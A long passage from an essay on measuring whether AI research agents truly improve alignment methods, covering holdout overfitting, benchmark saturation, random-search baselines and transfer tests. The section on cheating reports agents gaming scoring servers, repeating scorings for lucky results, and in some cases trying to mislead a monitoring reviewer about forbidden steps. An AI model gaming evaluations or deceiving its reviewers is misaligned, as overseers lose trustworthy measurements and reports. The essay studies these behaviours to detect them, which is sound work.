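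*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) shows how reusing a holdout set can produce a false gain. An analyst has 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no predictor can exceed 50% accuracy on fresh data. She sets half of the examples aside as a holdout set and looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the other half. She keeps only those that show the same correlation in the holdout set, which looks like a sensible precaution. She then builds a predictor in which the 500 strongest attributes vote on the label. It scores over 63% on the holdout set because the vote combines many small chance correlations that she selected using that same set.

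The proposed solution, Thresholdout, is a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. It compares a predictor's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, she receives the holdout score with random noise added. Each noisy score uses up part of a fixed budget, and the program stops answering when the budget runs out. If the analyst rarely overfits, the number of questions she can ask and still get reliable answers grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set.

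*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for leaderboards. The Ladder publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so nobody can exploit small fluctuations. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Under the Ladder, it grows at most with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 150 to 1,500 submissions therefore multiplies the possible error by 3.2 on an ordinary leaderboard and by less than 1.2 under the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on judging photographs, the ranking hardly changed.

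### Why human researchers overfitted less than feared

For almost a decade, researchers tuned image classifiers on the same two labeled image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

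A drop alone does not prove overfitting, because the new pictures may simply be harder. To separate the two explanations, Recht and colleagues compared models from a whole decade. If repeated use of the old test had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, since they came at the end of a longer series of adjustments to it. In fact they lost less. On ImageNet, the relation was roughly

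new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a model that was ten points better on the old test was about eleven points better on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.7. The ranking of the models barely changed on either test, and Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder pictures.

On Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, participants see their score on a public part of the test data, while a private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) compared the two scores across 120 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test examples, one whose data came from seven people, and one that did not split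 its data at random.

Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason for such results is that people who check a leaderboard only to see whether their latest submission clearly beats their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule.

### Whether agents behave differently

Kaggle contestants also make many attempts. Three of the competitions drew more than 24,000 submissions each, far more than the roughly 150 methods per failure in the August experiment. But the most popular competition had about 249,000 public test examples, while an alignment benchmark may have a few hundred. Agents that share every score and all their code can also use feedback more systematically than rival contestants.

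Limiting submissions may help less than expected. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed the agents' abuse of the scoring system only when it was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and continued the abuse.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from experiments with Claude agents on eight machine learning tasks. In one experiment, an agent that was told only whether each new model beat the best one so far did at least as well as an agent that received full scores. In another, a second agent condensed the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent then used this prompt and the training data to rebuild the model, without the original code or the validation data, and largely matched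 the original performance. A prompt this short can carry very little information about individual test questions.

The same agents overfitted when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short prompt. As a test for overfitting, this procedure flagged every checkpoint that exploited the validation data and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. The experiment does not show what agents with the same instructions would do if they saw only scores.

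The short-prompt check takes an observer little effort, and it also helps test the requirement that others can state and reuse a finding. A method that passes is easy to communicate, though it may still be useless on the next problem.

Bertran and colleagues also calculate how far a score can be off when the agent receives only yes-or-no answers. Fewer possible sequences of answers leave less room for overfitting. If N is the number of possible sequences, m the number of test questions and δ the accepted risk of being wrong, then

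margin = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2m)

With 5,000 questions, 50 attempts and seven improvements, the margin is 4.7 points at the last improvement. For a run with 150 attempts and ten improvements, the same formula gives about 6 points with 5,000 questions and 25 points with 300. These are worst-case margins, and actual errors will usually be much smaller, but a short test offers almost no guarantee after a long search. The August agents also received the scores themselves, which reveal more than a yes or no.

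An observer can check for overfitting by also scoring every method in the logs on hidden questions, without showing the agents the results. *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of research agents, takes the version that did best in validation and subtracts its improvement on the test data from its improvement on the validation data. A positive difference suggests overfitting. A single gap could also mean that the hidden questions are harder, an ambiguity that Recht and colleagues had to resolve. A gap that grows from the early methods to the late ones is stronger evidence of overfitting.

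### Cheating in the two Anthropic experiments

In the April experiment, some agents also broke the rules by exploiting accidental regularities in the data, picking models with lucky random seeds and misusing the scoring server. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and the agents found new ways around the patches that followed. The report does not give the frequency of cheating, so we cannot tell whether it was more or less common in August.

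In August, a monitoring model read the full record of every attempt after the run, including the agent's reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. The 39 confirmed cases were 2.4% of all methods. Most were repeated scorings. In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step; some cases fall into more than one group. They had little effect on the results. One reached the top three of its leaderboard, as a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well, and none became the reported method for any failure.

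The 2.4% is a minimum because it excludes whatever the monitor missed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent with a stronger drive for reward might manipulate the evaluation more seriously.

Scoring the same model repeatedly is good scientific practice if one reports the average. It became cheating here because an agent could hope to keep only the highest score. A leaderboard that shows each method's average over all scoring runs would remove that incentive and rank methods more accurately.

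### When a test stops distinguishing methods

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if the differences between the top models are too small to distinguish from noise and their scores are close to the highest level anyone has observed. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are still far below that level, the paper calls this stagnation.

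Their index starts with the difference between the best and the fifth-best score. They divide it by the expected error of that difference, which gives a ratio R, and calculate

saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is close to 1 when noise could explain the whole difference between the top models, and close to 0 when their scores clearly differ. Of the 60 language benchmarks examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less so. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks had private questions, too few to tell whether it helps.

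The same index works for a leaderboard of methods. Suppose the best method scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, here 20, so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate their comparison. This gives an index of 0.96, which counts as very high saturation. Using all 400 questions would give 0.44, which is moderate. When they changed this setting in their own checks, most benchmarks moved into a different category, although their order stayed largely the same. The index is therefore better for tracking one test over time than for declaring it saturated at a fixed value.

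A benchmark can saturate quickly when agents optimize against it. On reward hacking, the August agents needed only 44 methods to close 96% of the headroom. With noise of 2 or 3 points, the remaining 4% is too small to distinguish a good method from a better one. A search on sycophancy that levels off at 26% has stalled for some other reason, since about three quarters of the headroom remains.

### The middle of the leaderboard against the winner

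If further gains on a benchmark that methods have been optimized against still reflect real improvement, the winner should also beat an average method on a different test. Chen and colleagues checked this for deception and prompt injection. They ranked all methods that passed the capability check and scored above zero, then picked one from the bottom, one from around the 10th percentile, one from the middle and the winner. They put each through 100 three-turn Petri audits, where lower grades are better.

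| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Around the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On both failures, the middle method did about as well as the top one, so nearly all of the improvement in the audit came between the bottom method and the middle one. On deception, the bottom method left the model worse than no training did, although its benchmark score was positive.

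Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations and do not choose among them. The benchmarks may have a ceiling, beyond which a higher score no longer reflects anything the audit measures. The small target models may be close to the safest behavior they can reach with only 30 minutes of training. Or the returns may be logarithmic, in which case the audit results are still improving, but each further gain takes a proportionally larger gain on the benchmarks.

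Each explanation suggests an experiment. If the benchmarks are the limit, adding new and harder ones should let the agents improve the audit grade again. If the models are the limit, the same methods should do better with a larger model or longer training. If the returns are logarithmic, more methods from the upper half of the leaderboard should fall on a straight line when their audit grades are plotted against the logarithm of their scores. Luck may also play a part. The highest benchmark scores are the most inflated, so the true distance between the middle and the top may be smaller than it looks.

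The audits were also too few to detect a small advantage. On deception, the winner's grade was 0.2 points worse than the middle method's, with a margin of error of about 0.9, so the winner could be anywhere from 0.7 points better to 1.1 points worse. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take roughly 900 audits per method instead of 100.

### An exhausted test or an exhausted search

A flat score curve does not by itself show whether the test is saturated or the search has stopped finding improvements. Two longer runs in the August report illustrate the difference. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on the larger Qwen2.5-72B. Both groups tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. Their scores came from a Petri audit of 548 conversations, using the same coverage-weighted measure as the trial on Claude Opus 4.8.

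On the smaller model, the best score was 17.1 after one day, 18.3 after three and 21.6 at the end. On the larger model, it was 20.2 after one day and 38.7 by the third day, and none of the 112 submissions in the remaining 80 hours beat that.

The audit still had plenty of room for higher scores. On GLM-4-32B, one submission scored 48.0, more than twice the winner's score, and did better on nine of the ten behaviors. The evaluator rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Every submission that scored between 21.6 and 48.0 failed for the same reason. On the larger model, all 12 rejected submissions that outscored the winner also made the model refuse too much, and some reduced its mathematical ability as well. The agents had failed to find a way to make the model safer without making it less helpful, though Chen and colleagues point out that such a method may well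 exist.

Both winners only just passed the check on refusals. A model failed only if the whole confidence interval for its refusals lay above the limit, and for the winner on the smaller model, the lower end of the interval was exactly at the limit. After hundreds of submissions, the leader may well have passed this check partly by luck. The observer should therefore repeat the safety and capability checks when re-measuring a winner's score.

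A long stretch without a new best score is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the 227 scored submissions on the larger model had been independent draws from the same distribution, with no learning and no exhaustion of ideas, the best would have fallen among the first 115 about half the time, leaving a flat stretch at least as long as the real one. The following checks are more informative.

| What the observer does | If the test is exhausted | If the search is exhausted |
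|---|---|---|
| Scores a model that is known to be better | It does no better than the winning method | It does clearly better |
| Rescores the top methods on a harder or larger test | Differences between them appear | They remain close together |
| Keeps the test and changes the search, for example with fresh agents or longer training | The score hardly moves | The score may rise again |
| Reads the answers that still count as wrong | Many of the questions are faulty | Most are real failures |

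The trial on Claude Opus 4.8 illustrates the first check. The released model scored higher than the agent's best solution, so the audit could still detect a better one. The last check matters because a perfect score is often unattainable. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, such as wrong answers or ambiguous questions, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. If 5% of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and an agent can gain the last five points only by learning the key's mistakes.

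## Compare the agents with a search that learns nothing

A gain that holds up on fresh questions is real, but the agents' reasoning may have contributed little to it. Any sensible list of training methods contains some good ones, and a pipeline that tries 150 of them will probably find one. To measure how much the agents contributed, an observer can run a second search that draws methods at random from the same list, trains the same model with each, and uses the same budget. If the agents' best method closes 60% of the headroom and the best random draw closes 50%, the agents' way of searching added 10 points. The other 50 came from the list, the training set-up and the number of attempts.

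Two different baselines are called "random". Random sampling takes one draw, or the average of several, and estimates how well a typical method on the list performs. Random search makes many draws and keeps the best. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) defines it as a search in which every candidate has the same chance of selection and no result changes that chance. Agents that beat random sampling but only match random search have learned nothing from their results except which attempt scored highest.

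Researchers learned the value of this comparison from AutoML, the automatic choice of model designs and training settings. Elaborate search programs set repeated records in that field in the late 2010s, and a few groups then compared them with random search given a fair budget.

### How neural architecture search works

The architecture of a neural network is the arrangement of operations that turns an input, such as a picture, into an answer. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, automated part of its design at Google. People fixed the overall frame, a stack of identical building blocks called cells, and the program designed the cell. One round went as follows:

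1. A small network, the controller, writes out a cell as a series of choices. It picks two inputs, picks an operation for each from a list of 13, and decides whether to add the two results or place them side by side. It does this five times per cell.
2. A program builds a network from copies of the cell, trains it on the small images of CIFAR-10 and measures its accuracy on images kept out of training.
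3. The controller adjusts its own weights so that choices that led to accurate networks become more likely.

Five such steps allow about 2 × 10¹⁸ sequences of choices for a single cell. The search ran on 500 graphics processors (GPUs) for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days.

A research agent goes through much the same loop of proposing, training and scoring, though the controller receives only the score. Skipping the controller's updates and making every choice with equal probability turns the procedure into random search. Zoph and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and found it only slightly worse than the learned search. They concluded that their set of possible cells was well built and that random search is hard to beat.

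### Random search with a fair budget

Later programs cut the computation to a few GPU-days through weight sharing, in which all candidate designs use one set of weights instead of each being trained from scratch. ENAS combined weight sharing with a controller like the one above. DARTS replaced the controller with adjustable numbers that set how strongly each operation counts, and tuned them together with the weights. Both papers reported large leads over random search, but the ENAS comparison used only one random design, and the DARTS comparison used 8 on one task and 24 on the other.

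Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing as DARTS. They made it more efficient by stopping weak candidates early, so that only the best quarter in each round went on to four times as much training. Scores were used to choose which candidates to train further, but never to propose new ones. Early stopping let the search cover more than 300 designs in two GPU-days instead of 8. A second version also drew designs at random but used shared weights to compare them.

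The two tasks were predicting the next word in Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, and classifying images from CIFAR-10. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and lower is better in both result columns.

| Search | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | GPU-days | Error, CIFAR-10 | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline from the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 2 | 3.29% | 4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2 | 3.03% | 9 |
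| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 1.25 | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2 | 2.78% | 10 |

On text, DARTS appeared to lead by 3.7 points in the original comparison, but adding early stopping alone to random search reduced that lead to half a point. The top result for random search with shared weights was partly luck, since it reached only 56.5 when Li and Talwalkar repeated it with new random seeds. On CIFAR-10, six runs averaged 2.92% error, so DARTS kept a small advantage on images. Its rivals were no easier to check, because none of the 12 architecture-search papers that Li and Talwalkar examined from leading conferences had released everything needed to reproduce the results exactly.

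Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an even weaker baseline. They ran each search program ten times and compared the designs it chose with ten designs drawn at random, without any search. On Penn Treebank, the random designs averaged a perplexity of 60.1, against 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for a third program, NAO. On CIFAR-10, NAO and ENAS beat the random designs by less than half a percentage point, although the paper's significance tests suggest that the difference was not due to chance.

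### What had produced the gains

If a random design does nearly as well as a chosen one, the program may have failed to learn, or there may have been little to learn because all the candidates were good. Yu and colleagues could separate these explanations with NAS-Bench-101, a published table with the measured accuracy of 423,624 designs. It showed them exactly where each program's choice ranked. If a program's best find ranks r-th among N designs, the chance that it beats all of n random draws is

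P = (1 − r/N)ⁿ

The best design from ten NAO runs ranked 19,552nd, which gives a 62% chance of beating ten random draws. The chance was 24% for DARTS and 7% for ENAS, so both would usually have lost. The programs missed much better designs.

Yu and colleagues traced the failure to weight sharing, which produced a ranking almost unrelated to the ranking after separate training. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the two agreed at 0.195 for the largest image networks and at about 0 for text. When the researchers gave NAO and ENAS the true accuracies from the table, the programs' chances of beating ten random draws rose to 92% and 90%, which showed that they could learn from an informative score. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) reports a case in which the quick score was informative from the start. Short training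 ranked designs much as longer training did, and 20 designs from a trained controller reliably beat 20 random ones.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, examined the other explanation, that the candidates were all good. They compared eight search programs on five image datasets with random designs from each program's own set of candidates, trained in the same way. Their measure was

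relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy of searched designs − accuracy of random designs) / accuracy of random designs

The results ranged from −3.4% to +2.9%, and the random designs did better in 13 of the 40 comparisons. Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random designs from the set that DARTS searches. The worst reached 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the best 97.6%. These differences were so small that retraining 32 designs with another random seed changed their ranking considerably.

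The training recipe mattered far more than the search program. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs first in a basic way and then with every trick from recent papers, such as altered copies of the images, longer training and wider networks. The tricks raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, while the best search program had gained 0.69 points over random designs on the same dataset. One of the eight came within 0.25 points of the published record. Much of the progress that papers attributed to search came from people choosing good candidates and training them well. In 2021, Elsken, Staffler and colleagues, in *Bag of Tricks for Neural Architecture Search*, listed the failure to beat random search among the familiar criticisms of the field.

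An alignment pipeline has counterparts to both: the list of candidate methods and the training recipe. In Anthropic's August experiment, the list came from the literature survey and from what Claude already knew about training models. The recipe includes the number of training steps, the learning rate and the mixture of ordinary examples that protects the model's general abilities. If the agents improve the recipe early in a run, every later method benefits, and the winner's lead over the starting point is weak evidence for its central idea. An observer can check this by applying the winner's recipe to ten methods drawn at random from the log. If they score nearly as well as the winner, the recipe was the useful discovery. It may still be worth knowing, and it might carry over to other problems more easily than the winning idea.

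### What AutoML left behind

The searches also produced results that other people used, which is part of what accumulation requires. Zoph and colleagues took the cell they found on CIFAR-10, stacked more copies of it and trained the larger network from scratch on ImageNet. The network reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 points better than the best published human design, with 28% less computation. An object-detection system that used it beat the previous best result by 4 points. *ASAP* (2019) tested the reuse of cells more strictly by training several programs' CIFAR-10 cells on five other image datasets with identical code and settings, so the training recipe could not explain the differences. Its own cell beat the others on four of the datasets.

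It is less clear how much credit the search itself deserves, because random search had been only slightly worse on CIFAR-10. The reuse was possible because people had decided to search for a small cell instead of a whole network.

auto-sklearn, a tool that Feurer, Klein and colleagues presented in 2015, carries results from one problem to the next by design. It chooses a standard learning algorithm and its settings for a new dataset. Instead of starting from nothing, it looks up which earlier datasets resemble the new one and first tries the settings that worked best on those. This is accumulation in a narrow form, since a record of past work saves attempts on later problems.

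The table that Yu and colleagues used, NAS-Bench-101, may have been the most reusable product. Researchers built it by training every design in a restricted set. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) describes it as containing more than 5 million trained models, because each design was trained three times at each of four training lengths. Anyone testing a new search program can look up a design's score instead of training it. *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that training one design takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, so training the whole set once would take one GPU about 34 years. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) describes two successors to the table, one that adapts it for testing programs with shared weights and another that adds predicted learning curves.

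This published table gives the results of training every design, including hundreds of thousands of mediocre ones, so building it took no clever search. A pipeline that records only its winners can't produce such a table. The logs of the August experiment, which contain 1,601 methods and their scores, could serve a similar purpose for alignment, although they cover only what the agents chose to try.

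### Language-model agents against simpler searches

Unlike these older programs, research agents can read papers, rewrite code and explain their choices. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues that agents offer little beyond the classical tools if they only adjust numbers within a fixed design. Two comparisons from 2026 measure the benefit of some of the added complexity.

*FML-bench* gave six research agents 18 machine learning tasks, such as protecting the privacy of training data or making a classifier fairer. All used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, and each had 100 attempts per task in each of three rounds. They differed in how they decided what to try next. The simplest, a greedy hill-climber called Autoresearch, keeps a change if it improves the validation score and otherwise undoes it. The most complex, The AI Scientist v2, explores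 a branching tree of solutions and keeps a journal. On hidden test data, The AI Scientist v2 improved by an average of 0.193 of each measure's full range, and Autoresearch by 0.192. The other four agents averaged between 0.132 and 0.178.

The hill-climber did best on tasks where many small changes help but ranked near the bottom on tasks where few do. The researchers therefore built a seventh agent that climbs greedily until it stalls and then follows several branches. It reached 0.208, but it was tested on the same 18 tasks that the researchers had used to come up with the idea, so it still needs a test on new ones.

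The near-tie means that a sophisticated search procedure is not evidence that a pipeline learns more. It does not show that the language model adds nothing, because the hill-climber also got its ideas from GPT-5.4 and none of the six agents made random changes.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) did include a random search. The task was to improve the training of a language model with about 50 million parameters, and each attempt took five minutes. Every method had 24 hours of training time and three repeats. Some methods could change only 14 settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, while others could rewrite the training code. The score was the number of bits the trained model needed per byte of unseen text, so lower was better. All methods started at about 0.991.

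| Search | What it can change | Best score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0006 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0037 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Code | 0.9814 | 0.0096 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Code | 0.9770 | 0.0140 |
| TPE, a classical optimizer | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0142 |
| CMA-ES, another classical optimizer, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0171 |

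Random search achieved about a quarter of Claude's improvement, so by the rule at the start of this section, Claude gets credit for the remaining 0.0103. It may deserve less, because the random search was easy to beat. More than half of the random search's attempts crashed because they ran out of GPU memory, and a simple rule against oversized models would have prevented many of these crashes. Claude could also change things that the random search could not.

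TPE and Claude practically tied, since the gap of 0.0002 is far smaller than the variation between repeats. TPE uses no knowledge of language models. It divides past attempts into good and bad ones, estimates which settings are typical of each group, and proposes settings similar to the good ones. Part of what it learned was which settings cause crashes on this processor. None of what it learned remains after the run. An agent can therefore beat random search by a wide margin, as TPE did, while only repeating local optimization.

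The best result came from combining CMA-ES with Claude. CMA-ES proposed settings from a distribution that it updated after every result, and on 30% of the attempts Claude saw this distribution and could replace the proposal. Giving the language model more influence did not always help. When Qwen3.5-27B took Claude's role on 80% of the attempts, the score was 0.9902, worse than random search.

The comparison covers only one task. Unlike the agents in Anthropic's experiments, the language models had no tools and could not look up papers. Ferreira and colleagues also did not count running the language models against the budget, which favors the models.

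### Reading the logs instead of the score

Anthropic's April team considered a classical alternative to its agents, evolutionary search, which keeps the ideas with good scores, alters them at random and tries again. Wen and colleagues think its main weakness is that it relies only on the score. Suppose a promising method fails because the updates to the model's weights grow out of control during training. An evolutionary search would use only the poor score and might abandon the whole direction, while an agent can find the cause in the training log, lower the learning rate and run the method again. Wen and colleagues also expect agents to improve as language models do, while the rules of an evolutionary search stay the same.

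This plausibly explains how agents could beat a search that uses only scores, but the evidence comes from development runs, and the team did not confirm it at full scale. Ferreira and colleagues found that some methods built on Qwen3.5-27B crashed about as often as random search, even though the model's prompt included every earlier crash. When Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the code, only 5% of attempts crashed. How well an agent learns from failures within a run may therefore depend heavily on the model.

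The April development runs also included a setup close to a random baseline. When the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before it saw any results, the agents made much slower progress than when they developed ideas as they went. Many ideas that sounded well-founded did not work, and the agents used compute on them that they could have moved to other ideas after the first bad signs. This suggests that feedback during the run helped, and an experiment could measure how much.

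### A worked design for an equal-budget comparison

Suppose an observer wants to test a pipeline like the one in the August experiment on four alignment failures, with 150 attempts on each. The comparison needs three arms, all with the same language model, target model, training time and safety checks.

- **Full agents** read scores, training logs and earlier code, and keep their notes from one failure to the next.
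- **Score-only agents** work the same way but see only the proposals and scores of earlier attempts, with no training logs and no notes from earlier failures.
- **Random search** uses a fixed list. Before any training, the language model writes 750 complete methods for each failure from the literature survey. A program then tries them in random order, and no result influences what comes next. Wen and colleagues found that their pool leaned heavily toward a few techniques, so the observer should ask for a set number of methods per technique.

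The random list contains the same general knowledge the agents have, so any lead the agents have over it must come from what they do with their results.

Random search has a practical advantage here. Its attempts do not depend on one another, so the observer can score all 750 methods once and calculate from them how good the best of 10, 150 or 340 would be on average. The two agent arms need real repeats. If identical runs differ with a standard deviation of s points and each arm has k runs, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

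standard error = s × √(2/k)

With s = 5 and five runs per arm, the error is 3.2 points on one failure and 1.6 points on the average over all four. A lead of 10 points on one failure would be clear, but a lead of 3 would not. With the three repeats that Ferreira and colleagues used, the error on one failure would be 4.1 points.

An agent and a random search can make the same number of attempts at different costs. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) calculates how many random models one could train with the resources of one run of its search program, and gets between 15 and 30. In our example, the model calls for one agent run cost $960. The 150 half-hour training runs add $225 if a processor costs $3 an hour, for a total of $1,185. If writing and debugging one method for the random list costs $2, each random attempt costs $3.50 including training, so $1,185 buys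 about 340 attempts. The observer should report the comparison at equal attempts and the comparison at equal cost. If the quality of the methods follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 340 attempts is only about 3 points better than the best of 150. The whole design costs about $14,500 per failure, most of it for the ten agent runs.

Luck raises the highest score in every arm, so at the end of each run the observer retrains the winner, scores it on fresh questions and records only that score. The observer can then express the agents' lead as what Li and Talwalkar call the multiple of random search, which is how many times as much computing random search would need to do as well. If the agents close 40% of the headroom in 150 attempts and random search needs 450 on average, the multiple is 3. The multiple is easier to compare across failures than a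 lead in points, since 5 points may be easy to gain on one failure and very hard on another. If even the best of the 750 random methods falls short, the observer knows only that the multiple is above 5.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Full agents do no better than random search for the same money | The list and the recipe explain the gain, and the agents learned little from their results |
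| Full agents beat random search but only match score-only agents | Feedback helps within each failure, while logs and earlier notes add nothing measurable, which fits repeated optimization |
| Full agents beat both, with a multiple of about 3 on every failure | The agents search well but do not improve from one failure to the next, which also fits repeated optimization |
| The multiple rises, for example from 2 on the first failure to 5 on the fourth | The agents may be using what they learned earlier, which fits accumulation |

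Each of the five runs should take the four failures in a different order, because the last failure might suit agents better than the first. The growth of a lead is harder to measure than the lead itself because it is the difference between two leads. Its standard error in this example is about 4.5 points, so an increase of less than 9 points between the first and fourth failures could easily be chance. Showing that the notes caused a rising multiple requires a comparison with agents that start each failure without notes.

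## Try the finding on new data, new tests and larger models

Agents can beat random search by a wide margin and still end up with a trick that works on only one test. To find out whether a winning method is useful anywhere else, an observer applies it to data, tests and models that played no part in the search, and compares the gains:

transfer ratio = gain on the unseen test / gain on the climbed benchmark

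Both gains are measured relative to the untrained model and need the same unit, such as the percentage of headroom closed. A method that closes 60% of the headroom on the benchmark it was optimized on and 45% on an unseen one has a ratio of 45/60, or 0.75. A ratio of 0 means that none of the gain carried over, and a negative ratio means that the method made the model worse on the unseen benchmark.

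The climbed gain should come from a fresh measurement, because a lucky leaderboard score makes a method look less general than it is. If 5 of a method's 26 points are luck and it gains 21 points on the unseen test, the ratio comes out at 0.81, although the real gain carried over completely. The ratio is also unreliable when the climbed gain is small. If s_unseen and s_climbed are the standard errors of the two gains, then roughly

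error of the ratio = √(s_unseen² + ratio² × s_climbed²) / climbed gain

Suppose these errors are 7 and 4 points. A method that gains 60 points on the climbed benchmark and 30 on the unseen one has a ratio of 0.5, with an error of 0.12. Gains of 10 and 5 points give the same ratio with an error of 0.73, so the observer can learn almost nothing from it.

### Five kinds of unseen test

Unseen tests differ in how far they are from the original search. The table lists them roughly from easy to hard.

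| What is new | What stays the same | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Benchmark, format and scoring | The method fitted particular questions |
| Dataset | The kind of task | The method used a regularity in the original data |
| Benchmark for the same failure | The failure and the target model | The method fitted the format or phrasing of the climbed test |
| Larger model | The failure and the training method | The method depended on something peculiar to the small model |
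| Production system | Only the idea | Any of the above, or a problem in the engineering |

The order is not strict. A method can transfer easily to a model twice as large if the code, data and score stay the same, yet fail on a new dataset with the original model. Where possible, the observer should change one thing at a time, because if a method fails in production after five simultaneous changes, the observer can't tell which of them mattered.

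### The April ideas on mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

In the April experiment, part of the chat preference test was out-of-distribution, meaning it came from different datasets than the training data. But the agents' score included this part, so they were optimizing for it too.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the ideas on different tasks, in which the model judges whether a solution to a mathematics or programming problem is correct. They allowed themselves to retune settings such as the learning rate, but not to add or remove parts of a method. The best idea worked on both tasks. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gives its PGR as 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, compared with 0.97 on chat. Dividing by the chat score gives transfer ratios of 0.97 and 0.48.

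These ratios count everything above the weak teacher as a gain, including what older methods would have achieved. Most human-tuned methods reached a PGR of around 0.2 on these tasks. If we count only gains beyond 0.2, the ratio for mathematics barely changes, but the ratio for code falls to 0.27/0.77, or 0.35. The retuning may also have helped, so an observer should report the result with both the original settings and new ones.

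The other idea carried over to mathematics but failed on code. It relied heavily on the strong student's answers before training, and the student was much worse at judging code than mathematics. This failure is informative because, before using the method, others can check how well their untrained student judges the new task.

For the production test, Wen and colleagues chose EM posterior, a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat. It has the untrained strong model compare the two replies, using several prompts and both orders, and records the strength of the model's preference. It uses this and the teacher's confidence to estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example. It then computes the probability that each label is correct and trains the student on these probabilities. Finally, it uses the student's predictions to improve the estimates and repeats the cycle.

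The researchers applied this method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies people find helpful. The best configuration raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They explain that the untrained model leaned too weakly towards either reply on the production data, so the method had little basis for correcting labels. They suspect that they asked the model in the wrong way. They only had it choose A or B in a single token, and did not try letting it reason first.

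The production trial tested EM posterior, which was one of several top methods but scored well below the one that reached 0.97. The Decoder mistakenly reported that the winning method had failed in production. Nobody can compute a transfer ratio from the trial, because a gain of 0.5 points and a PGR of 0.78 are on different scales. The trial shows that one good idea did not transfer in the form the team tried, which is weak evidence about the other methods.

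### Shortcuts that survive an out-of-distribution test

Wen and colleagues had also planned to let the agents optimize their scores on mathematics and code. They dropped this plan because the agents found ways to score well there without using the weak teacher or the student's own abilities. On mathematics, the agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem is often correct. The programming solutions came from several language models, and the agents worked out how to group them by source model and which groups contained more correct solutions.

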